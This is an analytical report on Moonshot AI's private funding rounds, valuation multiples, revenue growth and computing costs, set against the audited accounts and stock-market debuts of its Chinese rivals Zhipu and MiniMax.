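| Late 2025 | $500 million | $4.3 billion post-money | IDG Capital (lead), Alibaba, Tencent | Completed | South China Morning Post |
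| January 2026 | $500 million | About $4.8 billion, probably post-money | Not known | Only reported | Miller for the valuation; Long Yue for the amount |
| By February 2026 | More than $700 million | $10 billion, basis unclear | Alibaba, Tencent, 5Y Capital | Completed | The Edge Singapore; Long Yue |
| February or March 2026 | $700 million | Between $10 billion and $18 billion | Not known | Only reported | Long Yue; DoNews |
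| March 2026 | Up to $1 billion | $18 billion, basis unclear | Not known | Sought | Bloomberg |
| May 2026 | About $2 billion | $20 billion post-money, about $18 billion pre-money by inference | Meituan's Long-Z (lead), China Mobile, CPE, Tsing Ventures | Completed | Bloomberg Law; Song |
| July 2026 | $3.5 billion | $31.5 billion pre-money, $35 billion post-money | Not known | Completed | TechNode; Eastmoney |
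| August to October 2026 | Not known | $50 billion, sought as pre-money | Not known | Reported as nearly complete | KrASIA; Eastmoney |

### What a completed round proves

In March, Moonshot was seeking a valuation of $18 billion. Meituan and several other large investors probably paid that price in the May round. They could study the company's books before they signed and stood to lose their money if they were wrong, a risk that people who leak an asking price to a reporter don't take.

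Yang told staff in his December letter that Moonshot could raise more from private investors than on the stock market, according to Wallstreetcn's *超额融资35亿美元，月之暗面逼近500亿估值*. The completed rounds support this. From January to July 2026, Moonshot raised about $7 billion privately, more than twice the $3 billion that IFR expected from its listing.

New money from investors made up nearly a quarter of the roughly $31 billion rise in the post-money valuation between December and July. An investor who bought in May had a paper gain of about 58% by the July round, while the company's valuation rose by 75%.

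Even in a completed round, investors pay the agreed price for only a small part of the company. They bought about 10% of Moonshot in May and another 10% in July. Some may also have had reasons to invest besides the return on their shares. Alibaba and Tencent, for example, run large cloud businesses, and AI developers spend much of their money on computing power.

### Why a share's price can overstate the company's value

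Preferred shares carry protections, so even a fair price for them can result in a valuation that is too high for the company.

Suppose a company has 90 million ordinary shares and sells 10 million preferred shares at $10 each, for a reported post-money valuation of $1 billion. The preferred investors can either take their $100 million back before anyone else receives anything, or convert to ordinary shares and take a tenth of the proceeds. The company has an even chance of selling later for $1.5 billion or for $50 million. At the higher price the investors convert and receive $150 million, and at the lower price they take the whole $50 million. They receive $100 million on average, so $10 was a fair price for a preferred share. But the company is worth only $775 million on average, and an ordinary share $7.50, so the reported valuation is 29% too high.

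Gornall and Strebulaev made a much more detailed version of this calculation for their 135 American companies, which had an average of eight classes of share. They took the rights of each class from the companies' certificates of incorporation, which are legal documents filed when a company issues shares. They then used option pricing, which values a contract by what it would pay in each possible future, to work out what the whole company had to be worth for the price the latest investors had paid to be fair. From that value they worked out what each of the other classes was worth.

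After Gornall and Strebulaev corrected for the protections, 65 of the 135 companies were worth less than $1 billion, and at 14 companies the reported valuation was more than double the fair value. Ordinary shares were overvalued by 56% on average. Some companies had given their latest investors especially generous protections. About 15% of the companies had promised these investors a minimum return in an IPO, 24% had let them block an IPO at a low price, and 30% had agreed to pay them before all other investors if the company did badly.

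The difference can be serious for someone who buys or receives ordinary shares. In their 2017 working paper, Gornall and Strebulaev describe a website that offered ordinary shares in Wish, an online shopping company, at 20.6% less than recent investors had paid for preferred ones. If another company had bought Wish for $750 million, the preferred investors would have got their money back and the ordinary shareholders would have received nothing.

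Outsiders can't repeat this calculation for Moonshot because the terms of its shares aren't public, and its listing application is still confidential. Correcting the May valuation of $20 billion for the study's average overstatement of 48% would give about $13.5 billion, but that average comes from American companies that raised money years earlier under different conditions. Moonshot raised far more than it sought in July, so it probably didn't need to offer investors generous protections in that round.

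Investors in the round that valued Moonshot at $50 billion had the most reason to ask for a guaranteed return like the one Square promised its investors. They were buying shortly before an IPO, at a price 43% higher than others had paid days earlier, and would lose money immediately if Moonshot listed for less.

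## Moonshot's revenue, users and computing costs

When Moonshot asked investors for an $18 billion valuation in March 2026, its sales were running at a little over $8 million a month. By August they were about ten times that. Both figures come from unnamed people and from what Moonshot told investors. The company was raising money both times and has published neither figure.

### Revenue from March to August 2026

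Moonshot's annual recurring revenue (ARR) passed $100 million in early March, about a month after the company released K2.5. The Chinese news outlet Jiemian reported this, citing people familiar with the matter, according to CnTechPost's *Kimi maker Moonshot's annual recurring revenue tops $100 million after K2.5 launch* (2026). ARR passed $200 million in April, which CnTechPost attributes to growth in paid subscriptions and business use. It reached $300 million in June, according to *China’s Moonshot plans IPO in 6 months after AI breakthrough* (2026), a republished Bloomberg story.

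In September Bloomberg reported that Moonshot had told investors its ARR passed $1 billion in August. *消息称月之暗面瞄准今年年底 20 亿美元年化收入* (杨, 2026) says the company was aiming for $2 billion by the end of the year. So ARR tripled in the three months or so to June and more than tripled again in the next two, after K3 came out. No newer figure seems to have been published by mid-November, when TMTPost's *Kimi估值500亿美元，月之暗面为什么急着拆掉海外架构？* (2026) still compared the target with the August figure.

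Full-year revenue for 2026 will be much lower than these rates. If monthly sales rose steadily between the reported months and ARR then stayed at $1 billion, the year's revenue would be about $550 million. If Moonshot hits its target in December, revenue would be about $760 million. Sacra lists $1 billion as Moonshot's 2026 revenue, but its text describes the same figure as annualised.

One of Bloomberg's sources said in March that monthly sales after the launch of Kimi Claw exceeded all of Moonshot's revenue for 2025. An ARR of $100 million is about $8.3 million a month. If the source was counting sales in the same way, Moonshot earned less than about $8.3 million in all of 2025, and investors that December valued it at more than 500 times its yearly revenue.

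That is possible, but it would be very little for a chatbot with millions of users. The source may have counted customers' advance payments. Some businesses were offering Moonshot spending commitments and prepaid guarantees worth tens of millions of dollars to secure computing capacity, and one such payment could exceed a month's ordinary sales. The claim is decent evidence that sales in 2025 were small, but it doesn't reliably show how large they had become.

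### What customers pay for

Moonshot disclosed in July that business use of its API, or application programming interface, brought in roughly 70% of its revenue, according to DIGITIMES's *Moonshot AI welcomes Musk challenge as enterprise API revenue hits 70%* (2026). The API lets customers' software send requests to models on Moonshot's servers. The 70% figure is one of the few revenue figures that the press attributes to Moonshot itself.

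Moonshot charges API customers $3 per million tokens they send to K3 and $15 per million tokens the model generates. Input that Moonshot's servers have recently processed and stored costs $0.30 per million tokens.

This is expensive by Chinese standards. Zhipu charged $4.40 per million output tokens for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek charged $0.87 for V4, according to Fortune's *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026), while the American company Anthropic charged $50 for its Fable model. Moonshot charged more than three times Zhipu's price and still had more demand than it could serve, at least in the first weeks.

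The rest comes largely from subscriptions to Kimi. In October 2026 these cost $19 to $199 a month outside China, and the higher tiers allowed more use and more tasks at once. Many people use Kimi free, so the number of users is a poor guide to income. According to Sacra, Kimi's monthly users fell from more than 20 million to about 9 million by the end of 2025. (Sacra evidently counts differently from Moonshot, which had claimed 36 million a year earlier.) Yet the number of paying subscribers rose by 170% after Moonshot released a new model in November 2025, according to Yang's December letter, as reported by SiliconANGLE (2026). Most of the users who left had probably never paid.

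### OpenClaw and the growth of overseas sales

OpenClaw has no model of its own. A user connects it to one, often through an API, and the agent calls that model repeatedly as it works through a task. Each call usually includes everything the agent has read and done so far, so OpenClaw uses far more tokens than a person chatting.

At K3's prices, a 1,000-token chatbot question with a 500-token answer costs about one cent. A modest agent task that sends 1 million tokens, nine-tenths of them stored from earlier steps, and writes 50,000 would cost about $1.32, bringing in about as much revenue as 125 such questions.

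Moonshot gained from this early because K2.5 was cheap and good enough for the work, and because the company moved quickly. Bloomberg described it as the first to capitalise on the craze, with Kimi Claw. Capacity soon ran short, and Moonshot's limits on how many tokens each API customer can process per minute tightened quickly after K2.5 came out, so businesses offered to pay in advance.

The OpenClaw craze was strongest in China, but Moonshot's overseas revenue overtook its domestic revenue in February 2026, according to Sacra. Overseas revenue was already rising quickly before OpenClaw took off, and Yang credited the November model with nearly quadrupling it in his letter. Differences in competitors' prices probably explain most of the shift. In China, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent give their assistants away, which makes it hard to charge for Kimi. Developers abroad were used to paying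 American prices, and Kimi looked cheap by comparison.

K3 shifted the business further overseas, with more than 70% of new users after its launch coming from outside China. That leaves Moonshot exposed to American policy. The US Treasury Secretary has suggested blacklisting the company, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot AI wants 30% of what US clouds earn from Kimi K3*.

### American products built on Kimi

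Several American companies have used Kimi models. Cursor, which makes software for programmers, used Kimi to help build its coding agent Composer 2. The chief technology officer of the delivery company DoorDash wrote in July that it gives "lower-level work" to K2.6, a model Moonshot released in April. The AI developer Thinking Machines used K2.5 to generate some of the early training data for its Inkling model. The data company Databricks offers Kimi to its customers as a "first party offering", according to its terms of use.

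These companies could have chosen almost any model, so their choice is good evidence that Kimi is useful. They may still pay Moonshot little or nothing, because K2's weights were free. The licence required only that products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue display the name "Kimi K2" (Willison, 2026). Customers could also rent a Kimi model from an American host such as Fireworks AI or Together AI, which then collected the payment.

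The best independent count of usage has the same problem. The Next Web's *Moonshot AI wants a $30bn valuation six months after being worth $4bn* (2026) reports that in June K2.6 was the second most-used model on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to models from many companies. OpenRouter has no obvious reason to flatter Moonshot, and the ranking is consistent with the reported growth in ARR. But it covers only OpenRouter's users, who tend to switch models readily. It also counts tokens served by other companies, which earn Moonshot little or nothing.

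### Charging the companies that host K3

Moonshot tried to fix this with K3's licence, which it published with the model's weights on 27 July. Under the licence, in Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3*, a company that sells access to language models as a service must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially if the company and its affiliates have total revenue above $20 million over any 12 consecutive months.

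The threshold applies to all of the company's revenue, including revenue unrelated to K3. Interconnected's *Kimi's tightrope* calls it "comically low", since almost every cloud platform that resells models already exceeds it.

The licence does not set a price. In August Moonshot was negotiating with Microsoft, Amazon and Google, according to three people cited in Reuters' *China's Moonshot in talks with Microsoft, Amazon, Google over K3 revenue sharing*. Outlook Business' *China’s Moonshot seeks revenue-sharing deals with US tech giants* reports that Moonshot wanted up to 30% of what the three companies earned from K3, similar to the terms it had offered other large customers. The two sides had not agreed on the split, who could see customers' data, or how Moonshot would check the number of tokens sold. Sacra reports that smaller platforms have signed revenue-sharing agreements.

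This income could be very profitable. If a host sold $100 million of K3 and paid Moonshot 30%, Moonshot would earn $30 million and the host would pay for the chips. To make the same profit on $100 million of its own API sales, Moonshot would have to keep its costs to $70 million.

But the licence exempts products that use the model only within particular features. A coding tool like Cursor's that ran K3 on its own servers would probably owe Moonshot nothing, though it would have to display the name "Kimi K3" if it earned more than $20 million a month. Companies that use K3 internally are exempt too. So the licence covers cloud companies that rent out the model but exempts many of the American products that made Kimi well known.

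### How the choice of month changes the revenue multiple

The table divides each valuation by the latest ARR figure at the time, then by the next one to be reported.

| Valuation | Latest ARR | Multiple | Next ARR | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026: $18 billion | Early March: $100 million | 180 | April: $200 million | 90 |
| May 2026: $20 billion | April: $200 million | 100 | June: $300 million | 67 |
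| July 2026: $35 billion | June: $300 million | 117 | August: $1 billion | 35 |
| October 2026: $50 billion | August: $1 billion | 50 | December target: $2 billion | 25 |

Investors probably didn't become much more cautious between July and October, though the first set of multiples makes it look that way. Moonshot was already asking for a $50 billion valuation at the end of July, when the latest reported ARR was $300 million and the multiple would have been 167. The multiple then fell because ARR more than tripled while the valuation stayed the same.

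The ratio of Moonshot's valuation to its revenue varies widely with the revenue figure used. In June The Next Web divided the $30 billion valuation that Moonshot was seeking by April's ARR and got 150, but June's ARR gives 100. The article called its result a price-to-sales ratio, which normally uses a full year's sales. On the rough estimates of 2026 revenue above, a $50 billion valuation would be between 65 and 90 times the year's sales.

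Investors can ask to see recent sales before they sign, so they often use a newer figure than the latest public one. This matters most for the July round, because K3 came out while Moonshot was still raising the money. Anyone who saw the first orders would have expected much more than $300 million, so the multiple of 117 probably overstates what those investors thought they were paying. The March multiple is harder to dismiss. ARR doubled by April, but even at 90 times that higher figure, buyers needed several more years of rapid growth to justify the price.

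### What ARR leaves out

Some companies use ARR to mean an annualised run rate, which scales up all recent sales to a full year, recurring or not. TMTPost's *ARR 3亿美元的Kimi，为什么还在追着投资人要钱？* points out that this can differ a lot from annual recurring revenue at a company that charges by use. It is not publicly known which measure Moonshot uses.

If someone paid $39 in August to try K3 and cancelled in September, a run rate would count that person as $468 of yearly revenue. Even if Moonshot refunded the $39, the run rate could include it, depending on when the company calculated it. The most important missing number is churn, the share of customers who leave in a given period, because August was the first full month after K3's release and must have included many people who were only trying it. Developers can leave even faster than subscribers, and rivals' newer models have since overtaken K3 on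 some tests.

August's revenue may also have understated demand, because Moonshot had been turning customers away in July for lack of chips. If it added capacity in the autumn, sales could have kept rising even as some of the early customers left. Moonshot has not released its September and October revenue, which would show which effect was larger.

A few large customers may account for much of Moonshot's revenue, since 70% of it comes from businesses and developers and some clients have offered commitments in the tens of millions. A client that spent $20 million a year would have made up a fifth of Moonshot's ARR in March but only 2% in August. Growth will therefore have reduced the risk of relying on a few customers, unless their spending grew as well.

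ARR also does not account for costs. Zhipu and MiniMax publish their gross margins, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of providing the service, but Moonshot does not. Dina (2026), in *Moonshot chases $50bn valuation with a double raise*, describes open-weight AI as a loss-making business. That judgement is about open-weight AI in general, and nobody outside Moonshot and its investors can check it against the company's accounts.

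### Chips and computing costs

Moonshot had only about 300 full-time employees at the end of July, so it almost certainly spends much more on computing than on pay. It spent roughly $100 million on advertising in 2024, before the cutback, about as much as its annual recurring revenue in March 2026.

K3 is cheaper to run than its size suggests because it uses only 16 of its 896 specialised sections, called experts, for a given input. But the whole model still has to be held in memory, and Moonshot recommends running it on at least 64 AI chips. TMTPost argues that Moonshot will depend on investors until one generation of its models earns enough to pay for the next, and that this has not happened yet.

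Moonshot had little spare computing capacity when it launched K3. Within 48 hours, requests had far exceeded its projections and its chips were close to their limit, according to TechNode's *Kimi K3 overwhelms capacity just days after launch* (2026). On 19 July it stopped selling new consumer subscriptions to protect service for existing subscribers, as Caixin's *Kimi K3 Demand Surge Forces Moonshot AI to Pause Sign-Ups* (2026) also reported. Eight days later it released the weights, which let other companies serve the customers it could not. Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* presents this as a competitive advantage, which it is, but Moonshot gives up most of the revenue from customers served by other companies.

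The source of Moonshot's chips is disputed. At the end of July, Bloomberg reported that Alibaba's cloud business had supplied the 20,000 Nvidia chips on which Moonshot trained K3, a substantial part of its total capacity. Several people close to Moonshot said the chips were H200s, the most powerful of Nvidia's previous generation. Alibaba denied supplying H200s. It did not deny the 20,000-chip arrangement but declined to say which chips were involved, according to The Next Web.

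The type of chip matters because of export controls. H200s were once off limits in China and are now available there in small numbers, according to Asia Tech Review's *Alibaba, Moonshot and the US government squabble over what trained Kimi K3*. In July Beijing was letting AI companies buy them to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck", as The Star's *Why China is finally letting AI firms buy the Nvidia H200* (2026) put it. Chips that arrived only then would have been too late for K3. The chips in the deal may also have been outside mainland China, since Chinese cloud companies sometimes rent restricted chips abroad and lease the capacity to customers at home. The 20,000-chip deal is fairly well established, but the type of chip and its location remain uncertain.

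Who supplies Moonshot's computing may matter more to its valuation than which chips it uses. Alibaba is one of Moonshot's largest shareholders and expects companies it backs to use its cloud, so part of the money investors put into Moonshot goes to Alibaba to pay for computing. The prices Alibaba charges Moonshot are not public. If Moonshot gets a discount, its costs are lower than they would be with an unrelated supplier, and Alibaba, whose Qwen models compete with Kimi, could withdraw the discount.

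Moonshot also wants Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200. Nvidia cannot sell them to China without an American licence. Michael Kratsios, a White House official, accused Moonshot of acquiring them illegally. A person familiar with the company confirmed that it had access to Blackwell chips through Southeast Asia but did not say whether it rented them, which is generally legal, or bought them, which would breach American rules. Moonshot's next model, K4, will be much larger than K3 and need more Blackwell chips, according to The Information's *Chinese AI Startup Moonshot Seeks More Nvidia Blackwell Chips for Next Model*.

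Financing documents that Bloomberg saw in November describe a deal in August in which Moonshot rented 32 servers with Nvidia's B300, a Blackwell chip, in the western Chinese city of Qingyang for 432 million yuan ($64.8 million). The servers' owner, a Beijing company whose website describes it as a drone distributor, had bought them from a company that mainly sells alcoholic drinks, according to Stan (2026), in *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China*. Moonshot disputes the documents and says it has no business relationship with the owner. After Bloomberg asked for comment, the records no longer mentioned Moonshot.

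If the documents are accurate, Moonshot agreed to pay about four and a half times the American rate for the servers, which would have cost roughly $14 million in the United States. Servers of this kind usually hold eight chips each, which makes 256 chips in all, the recommended minimum for running four copies of K3.

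## What the accounts of Zhipu and MiniMax showed

Moonshot had published no accounts by early December 2026, so its listed rivals Zhipu and MiniMax supply the only audited figures for companies of its kind. Their figures can be used to estimate how much of each dollar of sales Moonshot probably keeps and how much it has to spend to stay competitive.

Bloomberg wrote in March 2026 that Moonshot trailed both companies in turning its models into income. The accounts support this, with 2025 revenue of about $105 million at Zhipu and $79 million at MiniMax. Moonshot may have earned less than $10 million, if Bloomberg's source on Kimi Claw was right.

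### Two businesses that became more alike

In 2025 Zhipu earned most of its money by selling models to run on clients' own servers, according to a Reuters report on Stockopedia. The typical buyer was a large Chinese company or public institution that wanted to keep its data in-house. This work brought in 74% of revenue, according to the *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended 31 December 2025*, which Zhipu issued under its listed name, Knowledge Atlas Technology. Each client needs its own setup, so the work is closer to consultancy than to selling software. The gross margin on this work fell from 66% in 2024 to 49% in 2025 because Zhipu put more resources into each project.

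The other 26% came from developers and businesses that used Zhipu's models through its API. These sales grew from 29 million yuan in the first half of 2025 to 825 million yuan ($123 million) in the first half of 2026. By then they made up 86.5% of revenue, according to Zhipu's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026). Most of the demand came from customers using the models to write software. Zhipu was also cutting back its installation work, and some installation clients moved to the API.

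MiniMax started with consumer apps. They brought in 67% of its revenue in 2025, and 73% of its revenue came from outside mainland China, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). The two largest apps were Talkie (Xingye in its Chinese version), where people chat with AI characters, and Hailuo AI, which generates video.

In the first nine months of 2025, about 28 million people used MiniMax's products in an average month, but fewer than 1.8 million paid anything during the whole period. Paying users spent about $5 each on Talkie, which got 60% of its revenue from advertising, and $56 each on Hailuo. MiniMax had only about 2,500 paying API customers, but they spent more than $6,000 each.

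Those customers soon provided most of MiniMax's revenue. In the first half of 2026, its API and other business services brought in $74 million, eight times as much as a year earlier and 63% of the total, according to the *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026). Revenue from mainland China grew fivefold, which reduced the overseas share of revenue to 61%.

In March 2026 Moonshot looked more like MiniMax than Zhipu, because it sold subscriptions to consumers and API access to developers, and its overseas revenue had just overtaken its domestic revenue. But Moonshot had no equivalent of MiniMax's Talkie or Hailuo, and its main product, a language model suited to coding and agents, competed directly with Zhipu's. The best guide to Moonshot's costs is therefore Zhipu's API business, which made up only a quarter of the company in 2025.

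### Revenue, margins and spending

The table converts Zhipu's figures at the exchange rates Reuters used, about 6.9 yuan to the dollar for 2025 and 6.7 for the first half of 2026. Auditors checked the 2025 figures but not those for 2026.

| | Zhipu, 2025 | Zhipu, first half of 2026 | MiniMax, 2025 | MiniMax, first half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $105 million | $142 million | $79 million | $117 million |
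| Growth on a year earlier | 132% | 400% | 159% | 283% |
| Direct cost of sales | $62 million | $105 million | $59 million | $96 million |
| Gross margin | 41.0% | 26.4% | 25.4% | 17.9% |
| Research and development | $460 million | $317 million | $253 million | $297 million |
| Research as a multiple of revenue | 4.4 | 2.2 | 3.2 | 2.5 |
| Net loss | $683 million | $308 million | $1,872 million | $358 million |
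| Adjusted loss | $461 million | $292 million | $251 million | $293 million |
| Cash, excluding investments | $327 million | $594 million | $508 million | $931 million |
| Largest customer's share of revenue | Under 10% | – | 12.5% | – |

Zhipu and MiniMax each sold more in six months of 2026 than in all of 2025, but their margins fell. Zhipu's fell mainly because it replaced more profitable installation work with API sales, which had a margin of 24.6%, up from 18.9% in 2025.

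MiniMax's margin nearly halved in six months, from about 34% in the second half of 2025 to 17.9%. The 34% figure is calculated by subtracting the first half of 2025 from the full year. MiniMax presents the 17.9% as progress by comparing it with 12.1% in the first half of 2025, and doesn't explain the later drop. The cost of computing is a plausible cause, because Zhipu reported a shortage of computing power from February 2026, when OpenClaw raised demand.

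At a margin of about 25%, Moonshot's reported ARR of $1 billion in August would leave about $250 million a year for research and all other expenses. Zhipu and MiniMax each spent more than that on research alone in six months. Moonshot's margin could be higher, since it charges over three times as much as Zhipu for output and earns licence fees at almost no cost. It could be lower if Moonshot often pays as much for chips as the disputed Qingyang documents suggest.

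Zhipu and MiniMax almost certainly spend most of their research money on computing. In the first half of 2026, Zhipu spent 2.1 billion yuan on research, while its total pay, including shares given to staff, was 482 million yuan. Even if every employee had been a researcher, pay would have made up less than a quarter of research spending. The same calculation for MiniMax gives almost the same result. Moonshot has fewer employees than either company, so computing probably takes up at least as large a share of its research budget.

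Zhipu's balance sheet also shows how much the company depends on its computing suppliers. At the end of June, Zhipu owed them 1.4 billion yuan (about $212 million), twice as much as six months earlier. It had also paid 1.2 billion yuan in advance, mostly for computing, up from 116 million. A company that expects a shortage has good reason to pay early, but it loses that money if demand falls.

Zhipu's management described bigger improvements than its accounts show. According to the interim announcement, its average API price rose about 101% during 2026 and its cost of processing a token fell 80%. A business that kept 19 cents of each dollar of revenue before such changes would keep about 92 cents afterwards, but Zhipu kept 25 cents. Both claims may be accurate, since some of the price increase came after June and the cost saving may apply only to newer models or chips. Still, an investor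 who had only those two figures would have badly overestimated Zhipu's profits, and the public has only figures of this kind for Moonshot.

### Customers, suppliers and cash

Neither company relied heavily on one customer in 2025. MiniMax's five largest customers provided 19% of its revenue, down from 44% in 2024, and no customer provided more than 10% of Zhipu's. Growth had spread revenue across more customers, as it probably has at Moonshot.

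Zhipu may since have become more dependent on large customers. By the end of August, its ten largest customers were using its models 98 times as much as at the start of 2026, while total use had grown just over 40-fold. The comparison exaggerates the difference, because customers whose use has risen sharply are the most likely to be in the top ten.

Suppliers were more concentrated, with five accounting for 57.5% of MiniMax's purchases in 2025. One of the five was a group of subsidiaries of Alibaba, which was also a large shareholder in MiniMax. Alibaba is both a supplier to Moonshot and a large shareholder in it. MiniMax has to disclose its relationship with Alibaba as a listed company, and Moonshot would have to disclose its own in its prospectus.

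The cash figures help explain why Yang Zhilin was in no hurry to list in December 2025. Zhipu ended that year with 2.3 billion yuan, which would cover less than nine months of losses at its 2025 rate, although it also had 5.2 billion yuan in unused bank credit. MiniMax had more, $1.05 billion including investments, and had estimated before its IPO that its money would last about three years without the IPO. Moonshot had more than 10 billion yuan, over four times Zhipu's cash.

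Zhipu's listing then let it raise far more money. In July 2026 it sold new shares for HK$31.4 billion (about $4 billion), nearly seven times the cash it held at the end of June.

### Why net loss and adjusted loss differ

MiniMax's net loss in 2025 was $1.87 billion, but its adjusted loss was $251 million. Almost all of the difference came from its preferred shares.

MiniMax's venture investors could make the company buy these shares back in some circumstances, so accounting rules treat the shares as a debt. MiniMax recorded this debt at the shares' current value. When the company became more valuable, the debt grew, and the increase counted as a loss.

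Suppose investors pay $100 million for preferred shares, and a year later the shares are worth $300 million. The company records the $200 million increase as a loss, although it has not spent that money. If the business had failed and the shares had fallen to $20 million, the company would have recorded a gain of $80 million.

MiniMax recorded a $1.59 billion loss of this kind in 2025, about $1.28 billion of it in the last three months of the year, just before the company listed in January. Its adjusted loss for those three months was only about $65 million.

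At the listing, the preferred shares turned into ordinary shares and the debt disappeared, which makes the 2026 results easy to misread. MiniMax's net loss fell by 11% in the first half of 2026, but its adjusted loss more than doubled. Zhipu's net loss fell by 12%, while its adjusted loss rose by 12%. Mo and Baptista's Reuters headline, *China's Zhipu AI revenue quintuples in first half, loss narrows*, is correct about the net loss, but Zhipu lost more on its business than a year before.

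Zhipu's two figures for 2025 were closer together, at $683 million and $461 million. Its notes list only investments and convertible bonds as carried at current value, so a rise in its share price did not inflate its debt to investors the way it did at MiniMax. Net losses are therefore a poor basis for comparing the two companies.

Adjusted loss is better for that purpose, but it excludes the cost of the shares both companies give to employees, which came to 558 million yuan (about $81 million) at Zhipu in 2025. Paying staff in shares uses no cash, but it dilutes the other shareholders.

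If Moonshot uses MiniMax's accounting method, its first published accounts could show a very large loss. Its valuation rose by about $24 billion between December 2025 and July 2026, excluding new money. If preferred investors owned half of the company, that rise would produce a loss of roughly $12 billion. Readers of Moonshot's prospectus would therefore do better to start with the adjusted figure.

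### MiniMax's seven private rounds

MiniMax had to disclose its funding history when it applied to list, providing a rare record of what investors paid for stakes in a Chinese AI developer. The dates below are for the last purchase agreement in each round.

| Agreement signed | Raised | Pre-money valuation | Post-money valuation | Price per share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2021 | $31 million | $169 million | $200 million | $1.69 |
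| March 2022 | $50 million | $500 million | $550 million | $4.22 |
| May 2023 | $257 million | $900 million | $1,157 million | $6.91 |
| July 2023 | $50 million | $1,550 million | $1,600 million | $8.81 |
| March 2024 | $654 million | $1,900 million | $2,554 million | $10.46 |
| December 2024 | $123.5 million | $3,000 million | $3,123.5 million | $12.28 |
| August 2025 | $390.4 million | $3,850 million | $4,240.4 million | $15.14 |

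MiniMax's valuation rose 21-fold in less than four years, but its share price rose only ninefold because the company had sold new shares to raise almost $1.56 billion.

The record also shows that a round can take months to finish. Investors signed the last agreement in MiniMax's March 2024 round on March 15, but the last payment arrived eleven months later, in February 2025. The final money from the May 2023 round came in after investors had signed and paid for the next round. The disagreement over when Moonshot's May 2026 round closed is minor by comparison.

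For almost two years, investors valued MiniMax and Moonshot nearly equally. In early 2024 MiniMax was worth $2.55 billion and Moonshot $2.5 billion. Their valuations rose to $3.1 billion and $3.3 billion later that year, and to $4.2 billion and $4.3 billion in the second half of 2025. This makes the press reports of Moonshot's earlier valuations more credible, since they match documented prices for a similar company. It also means Moonshot's price was not unusual until 2026.

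Moonshot's revenue was much smaller, however. In August 2025, investors valued MiniMax at about 70 times its annualized revenue for the previous six months. In March 2026, Moonshot was seeking a valuation of 180 times its ARR. Investors were paying more for Moonshot's prospects, or for its founder and models, than for its existing sales.

### What investors could learn from the accounts in March 2026

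An investor considering Moonshot's $18 billion valuation in mid-March had less information than the table of results suggests. MiniMax had published its audited 2025 results on 2 March, according to MiniMax's *The Stock Exchange's Approval of the Company as a Commercial Company*, but Zhipu did not publish its own until 31 March. Zhipu's latest audited figures before then ended in June 2025, when its API business brought in 15% of revenue and made a small gross loss. An investor relying on these figures would have concluded that selling API access was an unprofitable sideline, a few months before it became almost all of Zhipu's business.

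MiniMax's newer accounts were also out of date by the time they appeared. According to Stock Analysis' *MiniMax Group Earnings Call Transcripts* (2026), its ARR had passed $150 million by February 2026, nearly twice its revenue for 2025. Moonshot's ARR passed $100 million in early March, so it was behind MiniMax on this measure too, but by much less than the 2025 figures imply.

The accounts are much better evidence about costs. They show that Zhipu made a gross profit of roughly 20 to 25 cents on each dollar from selling access to a language model, and that two companies with similar ambitions each spent around $300 million on research in half a year. Moonshot could hardly have avoided large losses under those conditions. Warren Yang writes in *Moonshot aims for meteoric valuation with a $3 billion Hong Kong IPO* that the company was unprofitable in September because of its computing costs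 and low prices. He expects investors to ask how many customers stay and what margin remains after server costs, but the rivals' accounts can't show either figure for Moonshot.

The accounts also cannot show whether Moonshot has overtaken Zhipu and MiniMax. Moonshot's reported ARR figures imply revenue of about $80 million in the first half of 2026, less than either rival's, but most of its growth came after June. Zhipu and MiniMax will probably not publish their results for the second half of the year until March 2027, so there are no full accounts yet to compare with that growth.

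## What the share prices of Zhipu and MiniMax showed

Investors considering Moonshot in March 2026 had few companies to compare it with other than Zhipu and MiniMax, whose share prices were public. But late that month the market valued each company at about $40 billion, roughly six times its January value, and neither stayed at that level.

### The two January listings

Zhipu listed first, on 8 January. It sold 37.4 million shares at HK$116.20 each and raised HK$4.35 billion (about $560 million). That price valued the company at about HK$51 billion, or $6.55 billion, according to Baker McKenzie (2026), the law firm that advised the banks. The shares opened at HK$120 and briefly slipped below the offer price, Zhou reports in *China's Zhipu AI debuts in Hong Kong*. They closed at HK$131.50, 13% above the offer price, according to Wang (2026) in *AI large-model company Zhipu gains more than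 13% in HK debut*.

MiniMax listed the next day at HK$165 a share, the top of its price range, and raised HK$4.8 billion ($619 million). Its shares closed at HK$345, up 109%, according to RTHK's *MiniMax share price doubles on Hong Kong debut* (2026). Its value rose that day from $6.5 billion to $13.5 billion, according to Caproasia's *China AI Startup MiniMax Hong Kong IPO Share Price Increased +109%* (2026).

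Members of the public ordered more than 1,100 times the Zhipu shares set aside for them. The figure for MiniMax was over 1,830 times, according to Bloomberg's *MiniMax jumps 91% in Hong Kong debut after $619m IPO* (2026). These numbers exaggerate demand, because small investors in a popular Hong Kong IPO often order far more shares than they want, knowing they will get only a fraction of their order. Orders from professional investors are a better guide, and Zhou reports that these covered Zhipu's international offering about 15 times.

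MiniMax could have charged more for its shares. It received HK$4.8 billion for shares that were worth about HK$10 billion by the end of the first day of trading. The buyers still paid about 40% more per share than private investors had in August 2025.

### From $6.5 billion to $40 billion

By 16 February, shares in Zhipu and MiniMax had each risen at least 300% since listing, according to Bloomberg's *MiniMax shares surge 25% in HK* (2026). MiniMax was worth nearly $30 billion on 2 March, the day it published its 2025 results, according to CnTechPost's *MiniMax reports 159% revenue surge in 1st post-IPO earnings* (2026).

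The steepest climb came a week later, when MiniMax's shares rose 24% on 9 March and another 22% on 10 March, to HK$1,220, according to Jiang in *MiniMax shares surge as OpenClaw boom fuels AI rally*. The rise took MiniMax's market value past that of Baidu, which runs China's best-known search engine. MiniMax's shares fell on 11 March, but the company was still worth more than Baidu, at HK$352 billion ($45 billion) against HK$338 billion, as Zhang and Liu report in *MiniMax’s Market Value Tops Baidu’s After Chinese AI Startup’s Stock Surge*.

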